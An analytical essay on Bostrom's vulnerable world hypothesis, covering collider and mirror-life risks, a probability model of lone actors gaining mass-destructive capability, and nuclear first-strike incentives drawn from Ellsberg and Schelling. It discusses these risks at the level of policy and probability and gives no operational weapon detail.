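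Bostrom suggests in a note that Type-0 is the limiting case of Type-1. A Type-1 vulnerability requires a few people who want destruction, but a Type-0 disaster can be caused by "normally responsible" people who proceed after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. Policing and world government therefore offer little protection, since nobody would be breaking a law and the government's own advisers might have approved the experiment.

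### Strangelets and particle colliders

Bostrom's clearer example comes from particle physics. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Physicists have suggested that "strange matter", which also contains strange quarks, might be more stable than ordinary matter and able to convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. If a collider produced a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, and it was negatively charged, it could attract and convert nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Several unproven assumptions would have to hold for this to happen, and models of strange matter differ widely on its stability and charge.

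Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva worried that collisions might produce strangelets or a black hole. They also feared that collisions might tip empty space into a lower energy state, starting a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The main argument that colliders are safe is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars all the time, often with far more energy than any collider can supply, and the Moon has survived. Piet Hut and Martin Rees, the astronomer who later gave civilization even odds of surviving the century, first used this argument in 1983 to address whether a collider could trigger the decay of empty space. Like Bethe's comparison with the stars, it does not depend on a correct theory of what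 happens inside the collision.

But the cosmic-ray argument has a weakness: a cosmic ray strikes matter that is nearly at rest, so whatever it creates flies off at high speed and has little chance to interact, whereas a collider smashes two beams head-on and may produce slow debris. Arnon Dar and two colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets would eventually end up in newly forming stars and destroy them, so the observed number of supernovae limits how often this can happen. They calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC, and this result became a key part of the collider's safety case.

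In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found another flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because all observers would be living on surviving planets even if collisions often destroyed planets. They corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

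In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded that black holes made at the LHC would pose no significant risk, but they gave no probability. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would make charged black holes too, and these would get stuck in the Earth, which has survived them. If both arguments failed, either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability for this disaster, though Mangano told an Oxford conference that the odds were below 10⁻⁴⁰.

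Even the strangelet case may not be a pure accident. Bostrom notes that scientists who allocate funds may value curiosity more than the public that pays does, and that nations compete for prestige in physics. Both are mild coordination failures. Apart from these, a fatal collider experiment would meet his test, because informed people all over the world considered the risk and were content to proceed.

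### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is so small that it is hard to see what could make it worth discussing. Ord and colleagues argue that no one should take such a number at face value, because it is the chance of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. What people need to know is the chance of disaster, full stop. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the two are related as follows:

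P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk of disaster is the sum of two terms. The first is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument behind it is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

Suppose that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. And even if it does, the reader thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, with odds again of one in a thousand. Then

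P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰, the answer would still be one in a million. Making the calculated risk smaller stops helping once the chance of error is much larger.

One in a thousand is a moderate estimate of how often careful arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation needed about 30 steps, so a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

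When a risk estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, but it could be much higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. There is no plausible mechanism by which a pencil could do that, so *not* dropping it seems equally dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. They also allow for errors in their own argument. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their method was wrong and readers should trust the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10 per cent would leave the overall estimate at about one in ten million.

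The weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. The figure of one in a thousand was only an illustration, and if the chance were one in a billion, the total would hardly differ from the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to estimate this probability, but they put the burden of proof on those who say it is tiny. Their calculation for the LHC used the world population at the time, 6.5 billion. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought a figure that low needed a substantive argument.

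Physicists can reasonably answer that a mistake in a safety argument usually leaves the world as safe as it was, as happened at RHIC, because a flaw in a paper does not make strange matter stable. The layered safety case for the LHC also helps, because the later arguments are meant to hold if the earlier ones fail, and Ord and colleagues praise it for this reason. Their formula gives good grounds for ignoring the difference between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴⁰, but it doesn't establish that the risk was anywhere near one in a million.

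A one in a million risk would not make a collider a Type-0 vulnerability either, because that type requires disaster by default. Even a thousand unprecedented experiments, each with an unrecognized one in a million risk, would carry a total risk of only about 0.1 per cent. Type-0 vulnerabilities become a serious possibility only if some hidden risks are much larger, and the formula cannot be used to tell whether any are.

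### Mirror life

Scientists recently identified a candidate for such an invention, the "mirror" bacterium, which no one has yet built. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

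On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and a 299-page technical report set out the evidence. Enzymes and immune systems recognize molecules largely by shape, so the defences of humans, animals and plants might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might still survive and spread if it escaped. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The scientists estimated that the ability to make mirror organisms was at least a decade away.

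John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells, has said that almost everyone agrees that mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". He also doubts that any laboratory could contain it with certainty. Ireland (2026) repeats Glass's remark in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* and adds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect.

Official bodies have taken up the warning, mostly by giving advice, and none of the steps described here has the force of law. According to the Russian-language news site KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios spread with catastrophic results, and the World Health Organization also puts them at least about a decade away. In July the research organization RAND proposed a strategy for ensuring that nobody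 creates them, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem. Many of those calling for limits would allow work on individual mirror molecules but not the creation of a living mirror cell.

The danger remains uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to KZ24, British scientific advisers have pointed out that the reversed chemistry that helps a bacterium evade the immune system might also hinder it from infecting ordinary cells. The case for caution does not depend on settling this, because creating a mirror organism could be impossible to undo if the pessimists are right, and most of the expected medical benefits come from molecules that don't require a living mirror cell.

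If the pessimists are right, mirror life looked like a Type-0 vulnerability in the making before the warning, because responsible scientists wanted to build it for good reasons and didn't know of the risk. Now that they do, it seems to fail Bostrom's test, since a well-coordinated world would presumably decide not to go ahead. If somebody builds it anyway, the danger will already be known. A person who released it in order to kill would be exploiting a Type-1 vulnerability, if the organism were easy enough to make. A country that built it for fear of a rival would be much closer to the imagined race with Germany.

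Mirror life arguably still counts as a Type-0 vulnerability. Bostrom asks only whether people would proceed after "an ordinary amount of scrutiny", and most inventions receive less than 299 pages from 38 experts before they exist. On that reading, the experts caught the danger in time through extraordinary scrutiny. Bostrom doesn't say how much scrutiny is ordinary, so mirror life could be classified either way. Because the definition depends on what is ordinary, a society can reduce its Type-0 vulnerabilities by making careful checks more routine.

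Convincing real examples of Type-0 vulnerabilities are scarce because once scientists identify a danger and agree that it is serious, people who can coordinate would stop developing the technology, and the case no longer fits. Any remaining Type-0 vulnerabilities, if there are any, are ones that nobody has yet recognized. Mirror life shows that experts can sometimes find such a risk a decade or more ahead, but the risks they have found are a poor guide to how many they have missed.

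## What if individuals could cause mass destruction?

Warnings help against hidden risks because most people will avoid an invention once they learn it could cause a catastrophe. Warnings help much less when the invention is easy to use and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", want the catastrophe. He defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of these people make civilizational devastation extremely likely.

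### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example starts from Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that Szilard instead discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, so he might ask the physicists most likely to have the same idea to stop publishing. Few of them would agree without knowing why, and explaining would spread the idea. Even if they kept quiet, physics would advance, and before long any inventive science student could work out the method.

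Suppose Szilard and Einstein then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside high-security government laboratories. The government could not explain its reasons in any detail without revealing the secret, so the ban would be hard to defend in politics and in court. The government would have to close university physics departments and dismiss their staff and students, who would wonder what it was hiding. Some would guess the secret and tell their colleagues to show that they knew. Someone who opposed the ban might publish the secret to prove the ban was useless.

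In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, although the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. The article's author, Howard Morland, thought secrecy helped the nuclear establishment carry on undisturbed. Bostrom connects such cases with what he calls the unilateralist's curse, which is that if enough people can each act alone, one of them probably will, even if it is very unwise. Spies and careless employees would also leak a dangerous discovery, and scientists abroad would make it for themselves.

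The remaining option would be to remove the ingredients. No society could give up metal. Governments could ban glass-making and confiscate windows and batteries, but broken glass would remain for years and people would hide batteries. Governments would probably not attempt any of this until bombs had destroyed a few cities.

In the ending Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed or abandoned, and people live without glass or electricity. The authorities pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic ending, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The survivors would remember the method, and the danger would return when they relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

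The story is a good test of remedies because each ordinary one fails for a clear reason, but it is less useful as a guide to what people might really invent. If glass, metal and a battery could cause a nuclear explosion, somebody would probably have caused one by accident in the nineteenth century. Chance is more likely to have already produced a result when the ingredients are common and the arrangement is simple. This gives some reassurance about simple devices made from household materials, but much less about organisms designed in detail, because accident is unlikely ever to produce the same design.

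### The trade-off between ease and destructiveness

A technology does not need to be as easy as this to create a Type-1 vulnerability. The more damage a single use does, the harder it can be to use. Bostrom compares three cases:

| Scenario | What it takes | Result of one success | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One "halfwit", a kitchen sink and an afternoon | A portable thermonuclear weapon | Definitely |
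| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | One bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | A biological agent that kills billions after a single release | Yes |

The second and third cases require the same effort and differ only in the damage. In the second case, if each small bomb killed 50,000 people, groups would have to set off 24,000 of them to kill 1.2 billion, or 15 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive, although a rich terrorist organization would be much more dangerous than it is now. In the third case a single group would be enough, and he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

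The danger to civilization comes from hundreds of people each destroying one city, without needing to meet or agree on anything. Even if building one bomb were easy, one person would find it very hard to build hundreds and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught.

The number of bombs needed to devastate civilization depends on their size. Three hundred bombs would each have to kill four million people to reach the threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. A hydrogen bomb in a very large city might do that, but a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would not. With smaller bombs, devastation would require many more attacks or a collapse of the world economy, which also meets the definition. Such a collapse seems fairly likely, since people would flee every large city once they knew that any neighbour might destroy it.

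The size of the attack also affects who is dangerous. Bostrom's list of people who might bomb a city includes extortionists, people seeking revenge, people with delusions and people who just want to see what happens. Most of them don't want to end civilization, and few strictly fit his description of the apocalyptic residual, but together they could end it if each destroyed a city. Surely far fewer people would use the biological weapon, because the attacker must be willing to kill billions at once or fail to understand that this would happen.

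### How many people would do it?

Bostrom argues that the existence of people willing to destroy a city "almost follows from the law of large numbers". If each randomly chosen person has some small chance of being willing, a large enough population will contain roughly the expected number of such people. He thinks human character and circumstances vary so much that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would take it. He also expects the first attack to spread the idea everywhere and so encourage others.

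Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat of punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them attacked once, an average of 150,000 deaths per attack would reach the threshold.

Only people who have the capability count, however. The physician John Sotos roughly estimated how many people might one day be able to misuse genetic engineering by counting scientific authors. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), he found about 1.56 million names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, with about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If one in a million of these people belonged to the residual, the larger group would contain about 1.6 such people on average and the smaller one 0.18. The smaller group would have about a one in six chance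 of containing any.

Ease of use matters so much because, on these numbers, the residual may well be empty if only 180,000 specialists can use a technology, but has thousands of members if everyone can.

Nobody has measured the size of the apocalyptic residual, and an ordinary survey could not. If it is one person in a million, a poll of 100,000 people would include 0.1 members on average, and far more people would tick the alarming answer as a joke or by mistake. Bostrom offers no count. His closest evidence is computer crime, where hackers have disabled city services to extort money, and others have done serious damage out of ideology or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than would attack a computer network.

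### Sotos's model

Sotos turned the same reasoning into a formula for how long a civilization survives. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, so for him a civilization ends when it can no longer communicate across space. The model has two parameters. E is the number of actors able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilization is still there after y years is

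C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

If E people can cause mass destruction and each has a small yearly probability P of doing so, the mean survival time is about 1/(E × P) years and the median about 0.7/(E × P). For example, if 1,000 people have the capability and each has a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of using it, the combined risk is about 1 per cent a year. The mean survival time is then about 100 years and the median about 70. The cumulative risk reaches about 5 per cent after five years, and civilization has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

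*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives further examples, assuming each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing mass destruction. The median time until this happens is 231 years with 3,000 capable people and 23 years with 30,000. With all 180,000 of the more experienced genetics authors, it would be less than four years.

Sotos counts someone as capable only if they can both make the weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilization. He estimates that E, the number of such people, is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. His larger figures are not forecasts for the present, because he gets them by assuming that some genetic technique, which nobody has yet described, gives this power to ordinary specialists.

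The model also assumes that the weapon never fails, that the actors decide independently, and that E and P stay the same. If the number of capable people grew by 2 per cent a year, the median of 70 years would fall below 45. But people might also find an effective defence in that time, which would bring E down to zero. Sotos replies that defenders would have to detect an attack, then develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease took hold. He adds that biology may allow so many different attacks that whenever someone found a defence against one, another would be available.

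The formula also assumes that everyone has a small chance of acting each year, so that the risk builds up over time, and this assumption deserves more attention than he gives it. If willingness is instead a lasting trait found in one person in 100,000, a group of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing nobody dangerous, and such a group would stay safe until new people joined. The truth is probably somewhere in between. People do change, through grief, illness or conversion to a cause, and new specialists qualify every year, so the risk would build up, but perhaps more slowly than the formula implies.

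P covers accidents as well as malice. In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) gives an example in which 500 people out of ten billion each have a "doomsday button". If each had a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade, the chance of disaster within the decade would be 99 per cent. This case falls between two of Bostrom's types. The owners know the danger, so it is not a Type-0 vulnerability, and none of them wants destruction, so the apocalyptic residual is not the cause.

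### Who would want to?

Torres thinks that most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, because they could not achieve their goals without people in it. The Irish Republican Army could not reclaim Northern Ireland by killing everyone, and the Islamic State could not rule the Middle East if no one lived there. The same applies to most states, including North Korea, as long as their leaders are rational.

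A few people would want to cause mass destruction, and some of them would become dangerous only if the means became widely available. Some believe the world must be destroyed in order to be saved, and some environmental extremists see human extinction as the way to save other life. School shooters and people like them want to kill as many others as possible before dying. Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering, and the philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this seems to recommend painlessly destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer. Few people who hold the view draw that conclusion, let alone plan to act on it.

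Not everyone on this list wants the same result. Torres notes that Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with bombs sent over seventeen years, wanted civilization to collapse but did not want human extinction. Someone with his aims would count fully as a threat under the ordinary vulnerable world hypothesis, which requires only devastation, but much less under the existential-risk version.

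Bostrom relies on the examples of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader prophesied a final war that his followers would survive. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001.

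These cases show that organized groups with money will try to kill on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that anyone would release something that killed billions. Al-Qaeda had political aims, and such a release would have killed its own supporters too. Aum Shinrikyo is closer to a group that would do this, because its members expected an apocalypse and were prepared to help bring it about, but they also expected to survive it. A group like either of them might use a plague if it wrongly believed that its own people would be safe.

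### Few, unskilled and unable to cooperate?

A sceptic can accept that such people exist and still doubt that they would succeed. Learning advanced biology takes years of patient work with colleagues, which does not suit most people who hate the world. The record is also fairly reassuring, because people who wanted to cause mass death have usually killed far fewer than they hoped. Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its biological attacks killed nobody. No group outside a government is thought to have owned a nuclear weapon.

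But Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda failed at very hard tasks. The moderately easy bio-doom scenario assumes that five semi-skilled people could do the task, so we can learn little from these failures about what would happen there. They do suggest that technologies may stay hard to misuse for longer than their published descriptions imply. Whether small groups are becoming deadlier in practice is a separate and disputed question.

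Skilled people aren't always stable, either. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organizations and politicians, and five people died. The FBI blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before he could stand trial. Employers also screen airline pilots carefully, but in March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew his airliner into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. Investigators have blamed a few other crashes since the 1990s on deliberate acts by pilots.

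This allows a very rough estimate of P. If the world has 300,000 airline pilots and one of them does this every six or seven years, each pilot has about a one in two million chance of doing it in a given year. That is close to the figure in Sotos's later examples. A man willing to kill 149 other people along with himself might still be unwilling to kill billions, so the rate for the worst weapons should be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

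The need for accomplices protects us more when an attack takes more people. Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that even Type-1 attacks probably require some minimum number of people working together. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a one in ten chance of backing out or being caught before the work is finished, and that losing one member ends the plot. A team of five would have a 59 per cent chance of finishing, and a team of fifty about half of 1 per cent.

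A random member of the public looking for accomplices would have to approach about a million people to find one. A cult gathers willing people in one place, encourages their beliefs and can give its other members tasks whose purpose they don't know. Five-person teams are therefore more likely than they would be if the one in a million people who are willing were spread evenly through the population.

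### Would a smaller residual help?

Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the residual. He compares it to the richest 1 per cent, a group whose membership keeps changing, and proposes shrinking the residual by limiting the totalitarian politics that he thinks radicalizes many of its members. Bostrom doubts that such efforts would achieve much. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

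Bostrom does not show the calculation, but his assumptions are enough to reconstruct it. Let R be the number of people in the residual who can use the technology, and K the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if R is at least K. Halving R prevents it only if K is more than half of R, because otherwise the remaining half is still enough.

In a Type-1 vulnerability the residual is already large enough, so K lies somewhere between 1 and R. Bostrom thinks we know so little about K that we should spread our expectations evenly over orders of magnitude. On that view, K is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. If R covers D orders of magnitude, a factor of two takes up log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, of one of them. So the reduction in risk is

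log₁₀(2) / D

This gives a reduction of 10 per cent if D is 3, 6 per cent if D is 5, and 5 per cent if D is 6. If the residual were 8,000 people, all of them capable, D would be about 3.9 and the reduction about 8 per cent, well within his range.

The result depends on the assumption about K. Someone who thought real weapons would do limited damage, and so put K between 1,000 and 8,000, would expect halving the residual to prevent a third of the disasters. Bostrom's estimate is low because he takes seriously the possibility that one or a few people would be enough to cause a disaster, in which case only reducing the residual almost to zero would help.

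Sotos's formula appears to give a more hopeful answer, but only while few people have the capability; reducing the number of dangerous people then helps a great deal, but it helps very little once almost everyone is capable. Halving P doubles the expected survival time. With 1,000 capable people and a yearly chance of one in 100,000 each, halving P would cut the risk over ten years from about 9.5 per cent to 4.9. But if so many people were capable that civilization could expect to last only a month, halving P would add only one more month.

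Bostrom accepts that a new dangerous technology may need special equipment and training, so for several years only the staff of a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use it. Screening those people more closely could noticeably reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare other defences. He sees two gaps in current screening. Someone rejected in one country can look for work in another with laxer rules, and the rules mostly control access to dangerous organisms, although information is increasingly the greater concern.

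## When would powerful states have reason to use a devastating weapon?

Bostrom defines a Type-2a vulnerability as a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, "face incentives to use that ability". Leaders with ordinary motives could therefore be dangerous, whereas only an unusual person would want to release a plague, which is why closer screening of laboratory staff helps. Devastation need not become easier to cause for this vulnerability to arise, as long as leaders have more to gain by causing it or more to lose by holding back.

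The actors are usually states, and there may be only two of them. Bostrom notes that if just one in a million leaders with nuclear weapons would launch a first strike, having a handful of such leaders would not be very alarming. The danger is much greater if most people in their position would find the reasons for launching persuasive.

This definition is looser than Type-1's, which requires that devastation be extremely likely. A Type-2a vulnerability requires only that powerful actors face incentives, and Bostrom doesn't say how strong these must be. Weak incentives would meet the definition but give little support to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which requires incentives so strong that someone would almost surely act on them.

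### Safe first strike

A state has a secure second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals both have this capability, neither gains much by attacking first, even in a crisis. Strategists call this strategic stability. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee stability. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, cites a warning by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that American forces could be very vulnerable to surprise. In that case, the Soviet Union might suffer less from American retaliation than it had in past wars.

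Nuclear strategists widely believe that both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans put much more emphasis on attacking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Submarines did the most to make these forces secure, because most experts thought no attacker could find and sink a whole fleet at once.

The other methods had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept some of its nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made accidents and unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened underground silos could protect missiles, but a state with enough silos to be sure of retaliating might also have enough missiles to destroy the other side's silos. Launchers that move by road are harder to hit, but the Soviet Union did not deploy them until 1985, a few years before the Cold War ended.

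Bostrom imagines a different Cold War, in which submarines are easy to track and nuclear warheads are more fragile, so one explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area. Missile launches are also very hard to detect, so a state cannot fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. Whichever side struck first would then destroy the other and escape fairly lightly.

The attacker would still suffer from fallout and a worldwide depression, and possibly from a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. But war planners largely ignored nuclear winter at the time, and a leader who wrongly believes that a first strike is safe has as much incentive to launch one as if it were safe.

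### How much suspicion is enough?

Suppose that peace costs nothing, striking first costs a, and being struck costs b, where b is larger than a. A state thinks there is a probability q that its rival is about to attack. If it waits, its expected cost is q × b. If it strikes, it pays a. It therefore does better to strike when

q > a/b

If a is 95 and b is 100, the state should wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. If b stays at 100 and a is 10, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough reason to strike first. If a is 1, meaning a first strike is nearly safe, a suspicion of just over 1 per cent is enough. This simple version assumes that a state that strikes first suffers the same harm whether or not its rival was about to attack.

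Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called this threshold the "critical risk". He warned that if it was low, a strike could look like a reasonable response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system sometimes produces. He proposed protecting one's own retaliatory forces in ways that did not make them much better at striking first. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles did this by making an attack worse for the other side, which brought its a closer to its b.

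He also showed how a defensive measure could backfire. Some people proposed putting unprotected, slow-to-launch missiles in Europe to strengthen deterrence. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the retaliation it would face for striking first. But they would do great damage if the United States fired them first. The missiles would therefore make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union and attacking more attractive for the United States, lowering the critical risk for both.

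Peace can also become less attractive. Ellsberg mentions losses in a limited war, defeats in foreign policy and uprisings at home. If peace now brings a loss of d, the threshold becomes (a − d)/(b − d). With a at 50 and b at 100, the threshold is 50 per cent in ordinary times, when d is 0. If a state is losing a smaller war and d is 30, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent, so its leaders have less reason to wait even though the weapons have not changed.

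It is somewhat reassuring that the United States never launched a preventive attack, although it was the only nuclear power until 1949 and had a large lead for years afterwards. Leaders may refuse to kill millions of people even when an attack seems to be in their interest, or may fear consequences that are hard to quantify. Bostrom remarks that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks making states more peaceable is difficult, but easier than changing almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual, because few states are involved.

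### Does fear feed on itself?

Each side can work out that the other is making the same calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this reasoning could turn a small suspicion into a large one. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

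Schelling found that fear does not build up in this way between rational players. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking by mistake or irrationally. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and thinking about each other's fears gives them no further reason to attack.

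Once the chance that either side will attack passes 50 per cent, its rival does better to attack. Each can foresee this, so both attack. The risk of attack therefore either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. This partly answers the worry that mutual suspicion alone will cause a war, but it offers little reassurance in the safe first strike scenario, where the threshold may be so low that the ordinary risk of a mistake already exceeds it.

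Fear can still build up through warning systems, which may miss a real attack or mistake something harmless for one. A more worried state will respond to weaker evidence of an attack, so it is more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has good reason to respond to weaker evidence too. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both end up at 2 per cent. If each instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both end up at 10 per cent, and if each adds all of it, the risk keeps rising.

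Both sides would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly. Schelling saw that this agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side could observe how long the other's commanders would wait to confirm an attack. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since it would also suffer from the rival's false alarms. Even this would help little in Bostrom's scenario, because no system could reliably detect a launch. Leaders would have to rely on vaguer signs, such as unusual troop movements or the evacuation of a city.

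### When conquest pays

The main reason to launch a nuclear first strike today is that it might prevent one by the other side. Bostrom considers what would happen if the attacker also gained something by winning. A gain of g would lower the threshold for attacking to (a − g)/b. If a were 50, b were 100 and g were 40, a 10 per cent suspicion that the other side would strike would be enough to justify attacking. If g were more than 50, a purely self-interested state would do better to attack even if it saw no risk of being attacked.

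Bostrom admits that it is hard to see how a large nuclear attack could benefit the attacker. But new ways of manufacturing goods or producing energy might make raw materials much more valuable, or a growing population might make farmland scarce again. Land and minerals would survive a nuclear war better than factories and skilled workers, though fallout could make them unusable for a time. The attacker might also gain politically, since other countries would have reason to take its nuclear threats seriously.

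Several scholars think conquest has become less profitable. Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that much of a modern economy's wealth depends on knowledge and on production spread across many countries, which an invader cannot easily seize. Erik Gartzke and others have made related arguments connecting economic development with peace. Peter Liberman had already disputed this view of conquest in 1993, arguing that ruthless occupiers, including Nazi Germany in western Europe, had extracted a great deal from industrial countries.

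Brooks and Liberman may each be partly right, because an occupier can seize coal and factory output more easily than it can force engineers to invent things. If so, replacing skilled workers with automated factories could make conquest more profitable again. Bostrom also lists motives other than economic gain, including security, national reputation and disputes over values, so falling returns from conquest make war less attractive but not irrational.

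### Gambling with everyone's safety

A Type-2a vulnerability can exist even if no one intends destruction, because the category also covers risk externalities, such as the gamble in the imagined first atomic test.

A 1 per cent risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, of which a country with 4 per cent of the world's population would suffer 3.2 million. Leaders who cared only about their own citizens would count one twenty-fifth of the harm and might accept a gamble that was terrible for the world as a whole. Competition strengthens this incentive, as in the imagined race with Germany, and Bostrom suggests that a race to develop machine superintelligence could create the same choice.

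Schelling described how states could deliberately use shared danger. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a threat to do something that *might* lead to nuclear war is more credible. He compared this to rocking a boat until the other passenger agrees to row. For example, one side might expose both to a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week the other refused to give way. After ten weeks, the total risk would be nearly 10 per cent.

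Other countries share the risk, although neither side has asked them. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues more broadly that states relying on nuclear deterrence accept a risk to humanity's survival for the sake of their own security. Supporters of deterrence would answer that it has also prevented wars between great powers, which would have killed many people in other countries. Whether deterrence is a risk externality in Bostrom's sense therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would have been without it.

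### Are nuclear forces becoming easier to destroy?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known recent argument that real deterrence is weakening. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Lieber and Press argue that states have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them, and that all three methods have become less reliable.

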